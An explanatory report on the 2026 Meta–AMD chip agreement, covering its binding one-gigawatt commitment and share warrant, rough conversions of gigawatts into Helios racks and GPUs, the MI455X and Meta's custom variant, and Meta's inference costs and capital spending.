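# The February 2026 agreement between Meta and AMD for 6 gigawatts of AI chips

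## What did Meta and AMD agree to?

Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, agreed to buy artificial intelligence chips from the American chip designer Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). The companies signed the contract on 23 February 2026 and announced it the next day. The industry now measures its largest orders by the electricity the chips need. Meta committed to buying a first gigawatt of chips and may buy up to 6 gigawatts over about five years. AMD in turn gave Meta a warrant, which is a right to buy up to 160 million newly issued AMD shares at a fixed price of one cent each until a set date.

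### The two companies and their chips

Billions of people use Meta's apps, and AI models recommend and rank what they see. Meta also develops general-purpose AI models, with the stated aim of "personal superintelligence" for everyone. All of this runs in data centres, buildings full of networked computers. Meta owns most of its data centres but is turning to leases to expand, according to Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026). It is also one of the largest customers of Nvidia, the leading AI chip company.

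AMD sells Meta two kinds of processor. A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose chip that runs a computer's ordinary programs. AMD's server CPUs are called EPYC. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw the images in video games, but they also suit AI, because running an AI model requires an enormous number of multiplications and additions. AMD's data centre GPUs are called Instinct. AMD designs its chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, as it does for Nvidia, Google and Amazon.

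AMD is a small supplier of AI chips. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, Nvidia accounted for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, while AMD was one of several designers with smaller but growing shares. Meta will use the AMD chips in addition to Nvidia's. Days before the AMD agreement, it had announced a long-term partnership to use millions of Nvidia's chips, as Chapman reported in *Meta signs AI chips deal that could go up to $100 billion* (2026).

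AI companies use GPUs to train models and to run them. During training, the chips process a huge body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, often for weeks, until it performs well. Inference means running the finished model, once for every question a user asks or every post an app has to rank, so the work grows with the number of users. The Decoder's *AMD basically copy-pasted its OpenAI deal for Meta* pointed out that both companies presented inference as a key use of the new chips, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spoke of "efficient inference compute" in the announcement. The same GPUs can also train models, and Meta already uses AMD's GPUs for both training and inference.

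### Why the order is in gigawatts

A gigawatt is a billion watts. It measures how fast something uses electricity, so "6 gigawatts of GPUs" sounds odd to anyone who thinks of chips as sold by the piece. Measuring chip orders in gigawatts is a recent practice. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, AMD listed an order from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as 6 gigawatts and an order from the cloud company Oracle as 50,000 GPUs. When AMD (2026) announced a deal with the AI company Anthropic in July 2026, it gave the size as up to 2 gigawatts.

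One reason is that electricity limits how many chips a company can use. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and expensive chips sit in warehouses if the grid or a new power plant cannot supply enough power. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* treats power as the most important number to know about a data centre. A company planning one has to establish early how much power the site can get and order chips to fit that limit.

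The other reason is that Meta's agreement covers several generations of chips, some of which AMD is still developing, and a count of chips would mean little when each new model does more work than the last. Power is a steadier measure. Epoch AI found that watts per dollar of AI chips have stayed roughly flat, because computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same rate. If that continues, a gigawatt of chips in 2030 will cost very roughly what a gigawatt costs now, and will do far more computing. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, already does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100, from 2020. The stable ratio of watts to dollars is an industry trend, not a term of the contract, but it helps explain why a buyer and a seller might both be comfortable measuring the deal in gigawatts.

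One gigawatt is about the average electricity use of Seattle. Epoch AI expects all AI data centres in the United States to need a total of 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, so 6 gigawatts would be between a fifth and a third of that.

The comparison is loose, though, because a figure in gigawatts can refer to the power of four different things: the GPUs alone, the servers that hold them, all the computing equipment in the building, or the whole facility with its cooling and lighting. Epoch AI has estimated the ratios between them, mostly from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems. At peak load, a server draws 1.53 times the power of its GPUs, because it also contains CPUs, storage and connections. Switches and other equipment between the servers multiply that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by 1.4. The facility therefore needs 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44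 times the power of its GPUs.

That factor of 2.44 greatly changes the number of chips. AMD sells its new GPUs in a rack-sized system called Helios, which holds 72 of them in its standard form, according to AMD's brochure. ABI Research, a technology analysis firm, describes a reference design for data centres that allows 246 kilowatts per rack. Dividing a gigawatt by 246 kilowatts and applying Epoch AI's ratios gives the following rough numbers.

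| What "one gigawatt" counts | Helios racks | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs alone | about 6,200 | about 450,000 |
| Complete racks | about 4,100 | about 290,000 |
| All computing equipment | about 3,600 | about 260,000 |
| The whole facility | about 2,500 | about 180,000 |

These are only illustrations, because Meta's first chips will be a custom variant that may draw a different amount of power, and the ratios come from a competitor's equipment.

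The companies have not made public which reading applies to Meta's order. In its filing to the US securities regulator, AMD used the phrase "gigawatt equivalent" without defining it. The word "equivalent" probably means that the companies convert chips into gigawatts at an agreed rate rather than metering power use, but that is a guess. AMD's February press release refers to "6 gigawatts of AMD Instinct GPUs", which sounds like chip power, but in July 2026 AMD wrote of "up to 6 gigawatts of infrastructure based on AMD GPUs", which sounds like something wider. A chip's rated power is also a maximum, as Epoch AI notes in its own estimates, and actual consumption varies with the work, so a contractual gigawatt of chips might rarely draw a gigawatt.

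### The contract

The most reliable account of the terms is AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026), the report that a US company files when something important happens to it. In it, AMD describes a "strategic arrangement" that governs Meta's purchases of Instinct GPUs. Legally, the arrangement is "Amendment Eight", dated 23 February 2026, to a master purchase agreement that Meta and AMD signed on 23 May 2023. A master purchase agreement sets the general terms of trade between two companies so that they don't have to negotiate them for each order. AMD issued the warrant under Amendment Eight, also on 23 February 2026.

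Meta, its affiliates and third parties authorised by the agreement may buy the chips. AMD did not name the third parties, and their purchases count towards the warrant only if they are for the sole benefit of Meta or its affiliates. The owner of a data centre that Meta leases could therefore buy the equipment on Meta's behalf, though nothing in the filing shows that this was the provision's purpose.

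AMD and Meta also agreed to align their plans for future chips, systems and software, though this is harder to define as an obligation. In practice, Meta's engineers tell AMD early what their software needs, and AMD designs for those needs. The custom GPU for the first gigawatt came out of this process. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told analysts on a conference call on 24 February that the two companies had started with Meta's workloads and designed the chip around them. She added that Meta's order does not overlap with OpenAI's.

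### One gigawatt is binding, six is a ceiling

Meta's obligation is much smaller than the 6 gigawatts in the headlines. In its 8-K, AMD reported "a binding commitment" by Meta to purchase "the initial one (1) gigawatt equivalent", and none beyond that. The other five gigawatts appear only as a condition of the warrant, since Meta has to buy all six to receive all 160 million shares.

The companies described the 6 gigawatts in different ways. AMD (2026) used the phrase "to Deploy 6 Gigawatts" in the headline of the joint press release, but "up to 6 gigawatts" in the summary below it. At the end of the release, AMD listed the deployment of 6 gigawatts and its timing among the forward-looking statements, which are expectations that a company warns investors may not come true. Meta (2026) wrote "up to 6GW" throughout its own announcement and did not mention the binding first gigawatt or the warrant.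 On the call, Su described Meta's 6 gigawatts as something AMD expected.

Mark Lipacis, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, asked Su how firm the orders were, whether Meta could opt out, and whether the contract had a "take or pay" clause, under which the buyer pays for the agreed quantity even if it does not take delivery. Su answered that "the first gigawatt is committed" and that AMD had very good near-term visibility. She did not say whether there was a take-or-pay clause, or what would happen after the first gigawatt if Meta changed its mind.

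If Meta bought one gigawatt of chips and stopped, the disclosed terms would not require it to buy more. It could keep the first portion of the warrant shares, which vests when AMD has shipped the first gigawatt, provided it also met the warrant's other conditions. It would lose the portions that depend on later purchases, because any shares that have not vested by the warrant's expiry on 23 February 2031 lapse. AMD would have sold a sixth of what it announced, though it might have wasted little design work. Jean Hu, AMD's chief financial officer, said the custom chip adds very little development cost because it is a variant of a GPU that AMD was already building.

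The warrant gives Meta an incentive to keep buying, whereas an ordinary six-gigawatt purchase contract would oblige it to. That incentive depends on the warrant's conditions and grows with AMD's share price. Meta can still stop if AMD's later chips disappoint or if it needs less computing than it now expects.

### Schedule and CPUs

AMD and Meta set the first shipments for the second half of 2026. By late October, Su had said that Helios was running at Meta, as Lilly reported in *AMD Bets $1 Billion On Meta* (2026). The first gigawatt uses the custom GPU, which is part of AMD's MI450 series, the 2026 Instinct generation. Later gigawatts are to use later generations, and Su said AMD was already well into developing the next one, the MI500. She described the whole deal as "6 gigawatts over five years", which matches the warrant's term. Since shipments began in the second half of 2026, Meta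 would have to take around 1.3 gigawatts a year on average to reach 6 by the time the warrant expires. Neither company has given a deadline for completing even the first gigawatt.

The agreement also covers CPUs, though this part attracted less attention. Meta will be one of the first customers to deploy in volume AMD's sixth-generation EPYC processor, code-named Venice, and a related processor called Verano, which AMD designed with Meta's kinds of workload in mind. Some Venice chips will come inside the Helios racks, which have 18 of them and 72 GPUs in the standard configuration, and others will go into ordinary servers. Su argued that AI is increasing demand for CPUs because when a model acts as an agent, running code and calling other programs, CPUs do much of the surrounding work.

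AMD disclosed neither the number of CPUs Meta would buy as a "lead customer" nor any binding order for them. In the 8-K, it tied the warrant only to purchases of Instinct GPUs, so Meta would not earn shares by buying EPYC processors.

### What Meta had already bought from AMD

Before the agreement, Meta had already installed millions of AMD's EPYC CPUs, from the generations code-named Milan, Bergamo and Turin. According to Su, they run the majority of the core services in Meta's data centres. Su also said Meta had deployed "hundreds of megawatts" of Instinct GPUs from the two preceding generations, the MI300 and the MI350. The MI300X gave both companies practice in running AMD's GPUs and its programming software, ROCm, at Meta's scale. AMD later said that the work extended to training with the MI350 series, including training the recommendation and ranking models that Meta's apps depend on.

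Meta and AMD had also developed Helios together through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. They built it on a rack standard that Meta had introduced there.

Meta has run AMD's GPUs in production for two generations and knows their faults, which makes the first gigawatt more believable. But those earlier deployments totaled only hundreds of megawatts. If AMD counts power the same way in both cases, the binding one-gigawatt order alone is larger than everything Meta had previously deployed from the Instinct line, and the full 6 gigawatts would be more than six times that earlier total. Su told analysts that AMD would have done well without the agreement, and that its point was to do something "transformational".

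### What is public and what is not

AMD published the warrant but blacked out the schedules that contain its detailed conditions, and it did not attach Amendment Eight to the filing. Prices are the largest gap in the public information, since AMD has said only that it expects revenue in the double-digit billions of dollars per gigawatt.

| | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 1 gigawatt binding, up to 6 in all | Number of chips; definition of "gigawatt equivalent" |
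| Price | A broad range for AMD's expected revenue per gigawatt | Price per chip, rack or gigawatt; any discounts |
| Timing | Shipments from the second half of 2026; about five years in all | Deadline for each gigawatt |
| Products | Custom MI450-based GPU first, later generations after it | Which chips make up gigawatts two to six |
| CPUs | Meta is a lead customer for Venice and Verano | Quantities; whether any order is binding |
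| Buyers | Meta, its affiliates and authorised third parties | Names of the third parties |
| Stopping early | AMD can end the agreement for cause | Penalties; whether Meta must pay for chips it does not take |
| Warrant | Up to 160 million shares at one cent; outline of the conditions | Full vesting schedule and exercise conditions |

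## What hardware is Meta buying?

For the first gigawatt, Meta is buying Helios racks that contain AMD's Venice CPUs and a custom version of its MI450 GPU. AMD launched the standard version of the GPU, the MI455X, on 23 July 2026 and published detailed specifications for it, but has said far less about Meta's version.

### How AMD builds the GPU

An MI455X is a package of twelve pieces of silicon, called dies or chiplets, and twelve stacks of memory, rather than one very large chip. A single defect can ruin a die, so a manufacturer wastes less silicon by making smaller dies and joining the good ones. AMD can also use the most expensive manufacturing process only for the parts that benefit most.

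Eight of the dies do the calculations, and TSMC makes these with its 2-nanometre process. Two base dies underneath carry data between the other parts and hold a cache, a small, fast store of data in current use. Two more dies handle connections to the outside. The package has two matching halves. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*, AMD stacks four compute dies on each base die, and each base die connects to six of the memory stacks. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* reported that the package has 320 billion transistors, 72% more than the previous model.

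The MI455X uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed right next to the processor, each with a very wide connection to it. In HBM4, the latest generation and the one this chip uses, each stack's connection is 2,048 bits wide, twice as wide as in the previous generation, according to AMD's white paper on the chip's architecture. Each stack holds 36 gigabytes (GB), for a total of 432 GB in the package.

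### Why memory matters for inference

A language model writes its answer one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For every token, the GPU has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, from its memory. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 200 GB. The MI455X can read 23.3 terabytes (TB) a second, so it needs about 8.6 milliseconds to read the whole model. A single user can therefore get at most about 116 tokens a second, however fast the chip calculates. On the previous chip, the MI355X, which reads 8 TB a second, the limit would be 40.

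A GPU can produce more tokens per second when it serves many users together, because it can read the parameters once and generate a token for each user. In the time the MI455X takes to read one byte, it can do about 1,700 four-bit calculations. A byte holds two four-bit parameters, and each needs one multiplication and one addition per user, so each byte requires four calculations per user. By this simplified estimate, the GPU would have to serve more than 400 users at once before its calculating speed became the limit.

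Memory size limits how many users a GPU can serve at once. For each conversation, the GPU stores intermediate results about the text so far in a KV cache. If the cache took 1 GB per user, an MI455X holding the 200 GB model would have room for 232 users, while an MI355X would have room for 88. Many large models now use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token needs only a fraction of the parameters. All the parameters still have to be in memory, so these models need a lot of memory relative to the calculation they do.

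AMD's main figures for the two chips are below. A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations a second. The speeds are theoretical peaks, which real programs do not reach.

| | MI355X (2025) | MI455X (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 288 GB | 432 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s |
| Peak four-bit speed | about 10 petaflops | 40.3 petaflops |
| Bandwidth to nearby GPUs | 1.07 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
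| GPUs that can share memory directly | 8 | 72 |
| Maximum power | 1,400 W | 2,500 W |

AMD raised the bandwidth during development from the 19.6 TB/s it gave when it presented the design in 2025, and some later articles still use the older number. The power figure comes from a brochure that AMD (2026) published at the launch. Peak four-bit speed rose fourfold while maximum power rose by nearly 80%, so peak speed per watt is about 2.2 times as high. That ratio matters more than the speed of one chip because the order is measured in gigawatts.

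### How custom is Meta's version?

On AMD's February conference call, Barclays analyst Tom O'Malley asked what "custom" meant. Lisa Su answered that the companies had identified Meta's most important and highest-volume future workloads, then chosen a combination of AMD's chiplets to suit them. She said the changes extended to the circuit board and the whole system.

Jean Hu added that the chip needed no additional tape-out. In a tape-out, a chip designer sends a finished design to the factory, which makes a set of masks to print it on silicon. This is slow and expensive. Hu's remark suggests that AMD assembles Meta's GPU from dies it was already making for other customers. Without a new tape-out, AMD can still change the number of compute dies in the package, the amount of memory around them, their speed and their power limit, but it cannot add new circuits for Meta's software.

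AMD introduced another, similar variant, the MI450X, in November 2026. It keeps the MI455X's core computing and memory bandwidth but has eight memory stacks and 288 GB of memory, according to *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026). Peddie does not connect the chip with Meta.

AMD's variant is still a general GPU that Meta can program to run any kind of model, although its memory and speed determine which models it runs well. A fully custom chip, called an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), has circuits designed for one customer or task. Su said AMD was "not doing full ASIC", which usually takes much longer. Meta designs its own ASICs, including the MTIA 300, which has network connections inside the package and is optimised for training recommendation and ranking models (Meta, 2026).

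AMD has not publicly given the chip's memory size, bandwidth, calculating speed or power draw, either on the February call or in its July account of its work with Meta. The most specific figures come from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. Tom's Hardware summarised its report in July 2026 in *Meta to use custom AMD Instinct MI400 accelerators with 144GB of HBM4*. SemiAnalysis reported that Meta's version has six memory stacks totalling 144 GB, a third of the standard amount, and "significant decreases in compute". It said the chip is primarily for Meta's recommendation systems.

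The report fits what Hu said. Each base die connects to six memory stacks, so a chip with six stacks and less computing power could be half an MI455X, with one base die and four compute dies. That is a guess, but AMD could build such a chip without a new tape-out. At the standard speed per stack, it would have 11.7 TB/s of bandwidth, which is half the MI455X's bandwidth with a third of its memory. This would suit recommendation systems, which look up many stored entries about users and posts and do relatively little arithmetic on each. Because HBM is expensive, leaving out capacity Meta didn't need would also save money.

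Ranking posts is a form of inference, so both companies' emphasis on inference is consistent with a chip meant mainly for recommendations. It matters more whether the chip can also run large language models. The 200 GB model in the example above would not fit on one 144 GB GPU.

Tom's Hardware argued that if Meta's needs shifted towards language models, it could be left with a huge stock of unsuitable chips and might have to buy standard AMD or Nvidia GPUs as well. The risk is real, but comparing single chips probably exaggerates it. If each of Meta's racks also joins 72 GPUs, each rack would have 10.4 TB of memory, enough for very large models. However, a model split across more GPUs would run less efficiently than on the standard chip because the GPUs would spend more time exchanging data.

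### The Helios rack

Helios is AMD's first system that makes a whole rack of GPUs work as one computer. *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026) notes that before Helios, AMD's GPUs could share memory directly only in groups of eight. A model too large for one GPU runs on several, which have to exchange intermediate results for every token, so slow connections leave expensive processors idle.

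The standard rack has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and one Venice CPU. Six switch trays, each with two network switches, sit between them. Every GPU has three copper links to each of the 12 switches, so data passes through only one switch between any two GPUs. Together, the 72 GPUs have 31 TB of memory, 1.7 petabytes a second of memory bandwidth and a peak four-bit speed of 2.9 exaflops, or 2.9 quintillion calculations a second.

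These links use UALink over Ethernet, which sends data between GPUs over a version of the ordinary network standard. Customers can buy Ethernet equipment from many suppliers, but Ethernet was not designed for processors that share memory. When the first systems appeared in June, Shilov (2026) warned in *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* that the drawbacks of Ethernet could hold back performance. AMD argues in the white paper that its interface can be much simpler than a normal network card because it handles only short-distance traffic between GPUs.

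Each Helios rack connects to other racks through up to three network cards per GPU. These cards give the rack 43 TB/s of external bandwidth, compared with 260 TB/s between the GPUs inside. Software therefore runs best when the GPUs that exchange the most data are in the same rack.

A Helios rack packs 72 GPUs of up to 2,500 watts each into a small space and uses liquid to remove their heat. The trays slide onto power and coolant connections at the back, so technicians can replace one without attaching hoses by hand, and sensors detect leaks. AMD says that if a compute tray fails, only the group of GPUs working with it has to stop, perhaps returning to an earlier saved state, while the rest of the rack keeps running. This matters because, with thousands of racks, some hardware will always be broken.

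The cabinet follows Open Rack Wide, the standard Meta submitted to the Open Compute Project in 2025. It is 1.2 metres wide and 1.3 metres deep, much wider than the 19-inch racks common in data centres. The extra width leaves room for the trays, power supply and cooling pipes. Meta wrote the specification, so it can presumably plan its buildings around racks of this size, and other manufacturers can make equipment for the same spaces.

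AMD has little experience with complete racks, and it bought the server company ZT Systems partly to acquire that expertise, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Helios is a reference design that others can modify, and StorageReview pointed out that the units customers install can differ significantly from it. Meta's racks could therefore hold a different number of GPUs or use other network equipment. *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) gives a price of $5 million to $5.5 million for the standard rack, but nobody has published a price for Meta's.

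### Comparison with Nvidia's rack

Nvidia's current equivalent is the Vera Rubin NVL72, which also joins 72 GPUs. Tom's Hardware called Helios AMD's first system to truly compete with Nvidia's racks, and Morgan (2026), in *The Rackscale AI System Roadmaps That AMD Is Using To Chase Money*, considered AMD's hardware competitive "without question".

Most of the figures that directly compare AMD's and Nvidia's hardware come from AMD. The Nvidia figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from AMD's claimed advantages. Where AMD claims an advantage of "up to" some percentage, Nvidia's true figure may be higher.

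| Per GPU | Helios with MI455X | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 320 billion | 336 billion | Jon Peddie Research |
| Memory | 432 GB | 288 GB | Vendor claim: AMD |
| Memory bandwidth | 23.3 TB/s | about 19.4 TB/s | Vendor claim: AMD, via Peddie |
| Peak four-bit speed | 40.3 petaflops | about 35 petaflops | Vendor claim: AMD |
| Peak 16-bit speed | 5.0 petaflops | about 4.0 petaflops | Vendor claim: AMD |
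| Tokens per second, DeepSeek-R1 | 21,333 | about 16,400 | AMD's own test against Nvidia's published result, via Peddie |

Only the last row shows a test of a working model. In October 2026, AMD ran DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, under the settings of MLPerf, an industry benchmark. AMD claimed up to 30% more throughput than Nvidia's official MLPerf result. Peddie listed several reasons for caution, including that AMD ran the test in its own laboratory and did not submit it to MLPerf. The test also measured total output when all the questions are available in advance, so it does not show how quickly a user gets an answer.

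At the launch, AMD (2026) also claimed up to 30% more tokens per dollar than "the competition". Outsiders cannot easily check this because AMD does not publish its GPU prices.

More importantly, all these figures are for the standard chip. If SemiAnalysis is right, Meta's GPU has half as much memory as Nvidia's, whereas the standard chip has 50% more. Meta might still get more recommendations per dollar from its GPU than from Nvidia's, but no one has published a test of that.

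### What the CPUs do

Each Venice CPU in a Helios rack serves four GPUs. It prepares their data, assigns their work, manages storage and network traffic, and handles the results. It can also read the GPUs' memory directly, so the CPU and GPUs can share data such as KV caches without extra copies. The connection to each GPU carries 256 GB/s in both directions combined, about a ninetieth of the bandwidth of the GPU's own memory (HBM), so the CPU's memory cannot replace HBM when the GPU needs data quickly.

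Venice is a family of CPUs that AMD sells as the EPYC 9006 series, with 8 to 256 cores (Killian, 2026, *AMD Announces EPYC 9006 CPUs, Instinct MI400X GPUs, And More*). A core is the part of a CPU that can run a program by itself. The largest version has a third more cores than its predecessor, Turin, and Morgan reported that the top models do 1.8 times as much work per chip on a standard test. Helios uses a 96-core version with a high clock speed. AMD probably chose it because a CPU that feeds GPUs has to finish each small task quickly, whereas the 256-core version suits servers that run many separate programs.

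AI agents add to the general work of Meta's CPUs, and its recommendation systems also need plenty of CPU capacity. According to SemiAnalysis, a smaller GPU would give Meta a better balance between CPUs and GPUs for its recommendation systems.

AMD has said less about Verano. On the February call, Su promised only tuning for particular workloads, high performance per watt and a low total cost of ownership. She gave no core count, memory type or launch date. The emphasis on performance per watt makes sense for Meta because, in a data centre with a fixed power supply, any electricity the CPUs save can go to GPUs.

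### What ROCm has to do

Meta's engineers build most of their AI models with PyTorch, a programming framework that Meta originally developed. In PyTorch, a model is a series of operations, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. For each operation, the computer runs a kernel, a small program written and tuned for a particular kind of chip. These kernels and the tools around them are part of CUDA on Nvidia's GPUs and ROCm on AMD's.

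ROCm therefore has to provide a fast kernel for every operation that Meta's models use, including the table lookups in recommendation systems. It also has to move data among the 72 GPUs in a rack and between racks, preferably while the processors are calculating. If either part is slow, a program may run correctly but waste much of the hardware's capacity.

Meta has tuned its software for AMD's GPUs since the MI300X, but it may need to redo some of that work. Earlier Instinct chips ran calculations in lockstep groups of 64, while the MI455X uses groups of 32. ServeTheHome called the new design the biggest change to AMD's server GPUs since the Instinct line began almost a decade ago. AMD says its ROCm software lets programs benefit from the new chip without special adjustments. That is plausible for programs that rely on AMD's standard kernels, but kernels hand-written for groups of 64 may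 need rewriting to reach full speed.

The custom chip should add little to this software work. On the February call, Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst at New Street Research, asked how much of Meta's software effort would transfer to other AMD hardware. Su said "95-plus percent", because Meta's version uses the same architecture as the standard MI450. Meta's improvements would then help AMD's other customers, and Meta would benefit from theirs. Su's figure is a seller's estimate and covers only the two MI450 versions, not the move from older chips.

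AMD wrote in its annual report that ROCm supports more than two million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and that downloads rose tenfold in 2025. Those figures are weak evidence of how well ROCm runs Meta's internal recommendation models, which use far more GPUs than most public models do. Morgan thought AMD was making its software work with the help of large customers that badly want an alternative to Nvidia. Meta is one of those customers, so its own engineers do part of the work of improving ROCm.

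### How many racks and GPUs are in a gigawatt?

ServeTheHome reported that a Helios rack draws more than 245 kilowatts. The GPUs account for 180 kilowatts of that if each draws AMD's maximum of 2,500 watts, and CPUs, switches and other parts use the remaining 65.

Adding Epoch AI's 40% for cooling and other building overhead brings each rack's power use to 245 × 1.4 = 343 kilowatts. A gigawatt could therefore supply 1,000,000 ÷ 343, or about 2,920 racks, which would hold about 210,000 GPUs and 52,000 Venice CPUs. That is a small number of CPUs compared with the millions of EPYC chips Meta already has.

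Other assumptions give quite different answers.

| What the gigawatt covers | Racks in 1 GW | GPUs in 1 GW | Racks in 6 GW | GPUs in 6 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs alone, at 2,500 W | 5,560 | 400,000 | 33,300 | 2.4 million |
| Complete racks, at 245 kW | 4,080 | 294,000 | 24,500 | 1.76 million |
| Racks plus 20% for the building | 3,400 | 245,000 | 20,400 | 1.47 million |
| Racks plus 40% for the building | 2,920 | 210,000 | 17,500 | 1.26 million |
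| Racks, 14% for outside equipment, then 40% for the building | 2,560 | 184,000 | 15,300 | 1.10 million |

AMD's 2,500-watt figure puts the count for GPUs alone at 400,000, lower than the 450,000 that ratios from Nvidia's equipment suggest.

Tom's Hardware expected Meta's custom chip to use significantly less power than the standard version, which could raise the number of GPUs per gigawatt. If the chip drew half as much, 1,250 watts, and the rest of the rack stayed the same, a rack would need 155 kilowatts, or 217 with 40% added for the building. A gigawatt would then cover about 4,600 racks and 332,000 GPUs. That is nearly 60% more GPUs than in the standard case, but each would be less powerful.

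The columns for 6 gigawatts are less reliable because they are calculated as if the whole order were MI455X chips, and Meta will take later generations after the first gigawatt. Power per GPU rose by nearly 80% from the MI355X to the MI455X. If it rose by the same proportion again with the MI500, a gigawatt would power about 224,000 GPUs, compared with 400,000 MI455Xs, counting only the power used by the GPUs themselves.

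## Why did Meta want AMD's chips?

Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would use AMD's chips for "efficient inference compute" and that the agreement would help to "diversify our compute". Efficient inference means using less money and electricity to run AI models for billions of people, and a more diverse supply would make Meta less dependent on Nvidia. The warrant also gave Meta a financial reason for the agreement.

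### Why inference costs Meta so much

A company pays for each training run once, but it pays for inference every day, and that cost grows with the number of users. Meta has about as many users as any company. Zuckerberg told analysts on Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that 3.64 billion people used its apps each day in October 2026.

Most of these people never knowingly ask an AI model anything, but Meta still runs inference for them. When someone opens Instagram, Meta's software selects candidate posts and videos. A ranking model then estimates how likely the person is to watch, like or share each one, and the app shows those with the best scores. Other models estimate whether the person will respond to each advertisement. The software repeats much of this as the person scrolls.

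Hypothetically, if each person opened an app ten times a day and a model scored 500 candidates each time, it would compute 18 trillion scores a day, or about 210 million a second. Each score takes far less computation than a chatbot's answer, but at that volume a small saving on each is worth a lot.

This work also brings in nearly all of Meta's revenue. Advertising contributed $63.06 billion of the company's $64.60 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier, and the average price per ad rose 14%. Showing more ads requires more inference. Better predictions can also raise ad prices, because advertisers pay more to reach people who are likely to respond, so Meta has a reason to keep making its ranking models larger.

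Meta has since added Muse, a personal AI agent that shops, handles email and does other tasks for its user. Muse needs much more computing per user because an agent may run a large language model many times to complete one request. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set it up in its first month and a half, and about a quarter of them use it on any given day. Meta also built Muse a secure virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that runs on a server. The virtual machine needs CPUs as well as GPUs.

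Those figures imply about 2.5 million daily users, less than a thousandth of the number who use Meta's apps. If Muse reached everyone on those apps and a quarter used it daily, it would have 910 million daily users, or 364 times as many. Zuckerberg plans to make Muse use computing ten times more efficiently within a year, according to *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. Even then, 364 times as many users would need about 36 times as much computing.

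Meta was short of computing capacity before it signed the AMD agreement. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, Meta (2025) told investors that its computing needs had "continued to expand meaningfully", even compared with what it had expected three months earlier. Muse's early success can't have been a reason for signing, because Muse came out months after the agreement.

### Do AMD's chips only do inference?

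Meta also trains models on AMD's GPUs. AMD said on 27 October 2026 that Meta used Instinct GPUs in production for training as well as for ranking and recommendation, according to *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta* (Dina, 2026). In February, AMD had already listed the "development and deployment" of advanced AI models among the partnership's purposes, and developing a model includes training it.

Most of the new chips will therefore probably be used for inference, which Zuckerberg emphasized. However, Meta also has to retrain its ranking models regularly, because people's interests change and new posts keep arriving. Meta's GPU, which is reportedly designed mainly for recommendation systems, could do both inference and training.

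AMD has been less specific about Meta's language models. In the October statement, it said its EPYC CPUs supported the computing behind Muse, while it listed training, ranking and recommendation as the production work for Instinct GPUs. It also said Instinct GPUs could run Muse Spark Open, a family of Meta's models, from the day of its release. That shows the models work on AMD's hardware, but not how much of Muse's traffic Meta sends there.

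Zuckerberg's claim that the AMD chips are "efficient" for Meta is hard to check without a published price or test of the custom GPU. The best argument for it is that AMD designed the chip around Meta's workloads, so Meta should be paying for less unused hardware. Getting 10% more work per watt from a gigawatt of chips would also give Meta the equivalent of another 100 megawatts without a new power connection.

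### Meta Compute and capital spending

Meta described the AMD agreement as part of Meta Compute, a company-wide programme to build data centres and secure the chips and power for them. Zuckerberg announced the programme on 12 January 2026, six weeks before the agreement. He said Meta planned to build "tens of gigawatts this decade" and eventually hundreds, according to Axios' *Meta launches new "Meta Compute" initiative to build AI infrastructure* (2026).

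Two executives lead the programme. Santosh Janardhan runs the technical side, including data centres, software and Meta's own chips, according to Fortune (2026). Daniel Gross, who joined Meta in 2025 after co-founding the AI company Safe Superintelligence, plans for the longer term. TechRadar (2026) described his job as forecasting computing needs and building supply chains that can deliver hardware "at multi gigawatt scale". The AMD agreement, which covers up to 6 gigawatts of chips over five years, fits that job closely.

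Fierce Network's *New Meta Compute initiative has lofty goals* listed processors and power among the main obstacles to the programme. A company that wants tens of gigawatts within a few years may not be able to get enough chips from one supplier.

Meta's spending has risen with these plans. Its latest forecast for 2026 capital spending, which pays for long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, is $135 billion to $145 billion, according to Gerut (2026) in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. Meta has raised the bottom of this range twice, from $125 billion to $130 billion in July (Meta, 2026) and then to $135 billion, without changing the top.

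Meta spent $19.8 billion in the first quarter, $31.1 billion in the second and $34.9 billion in the third. It would have to spend about $49 billion in the fourth quarter to reach the bottom of its forecast, and about $59 billion to reach the top. The first AMD racks arrived while this spending was accelerating.

The spending has used up Meta's spare cash. Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, was minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Meta raised money from investors soon afterwards.

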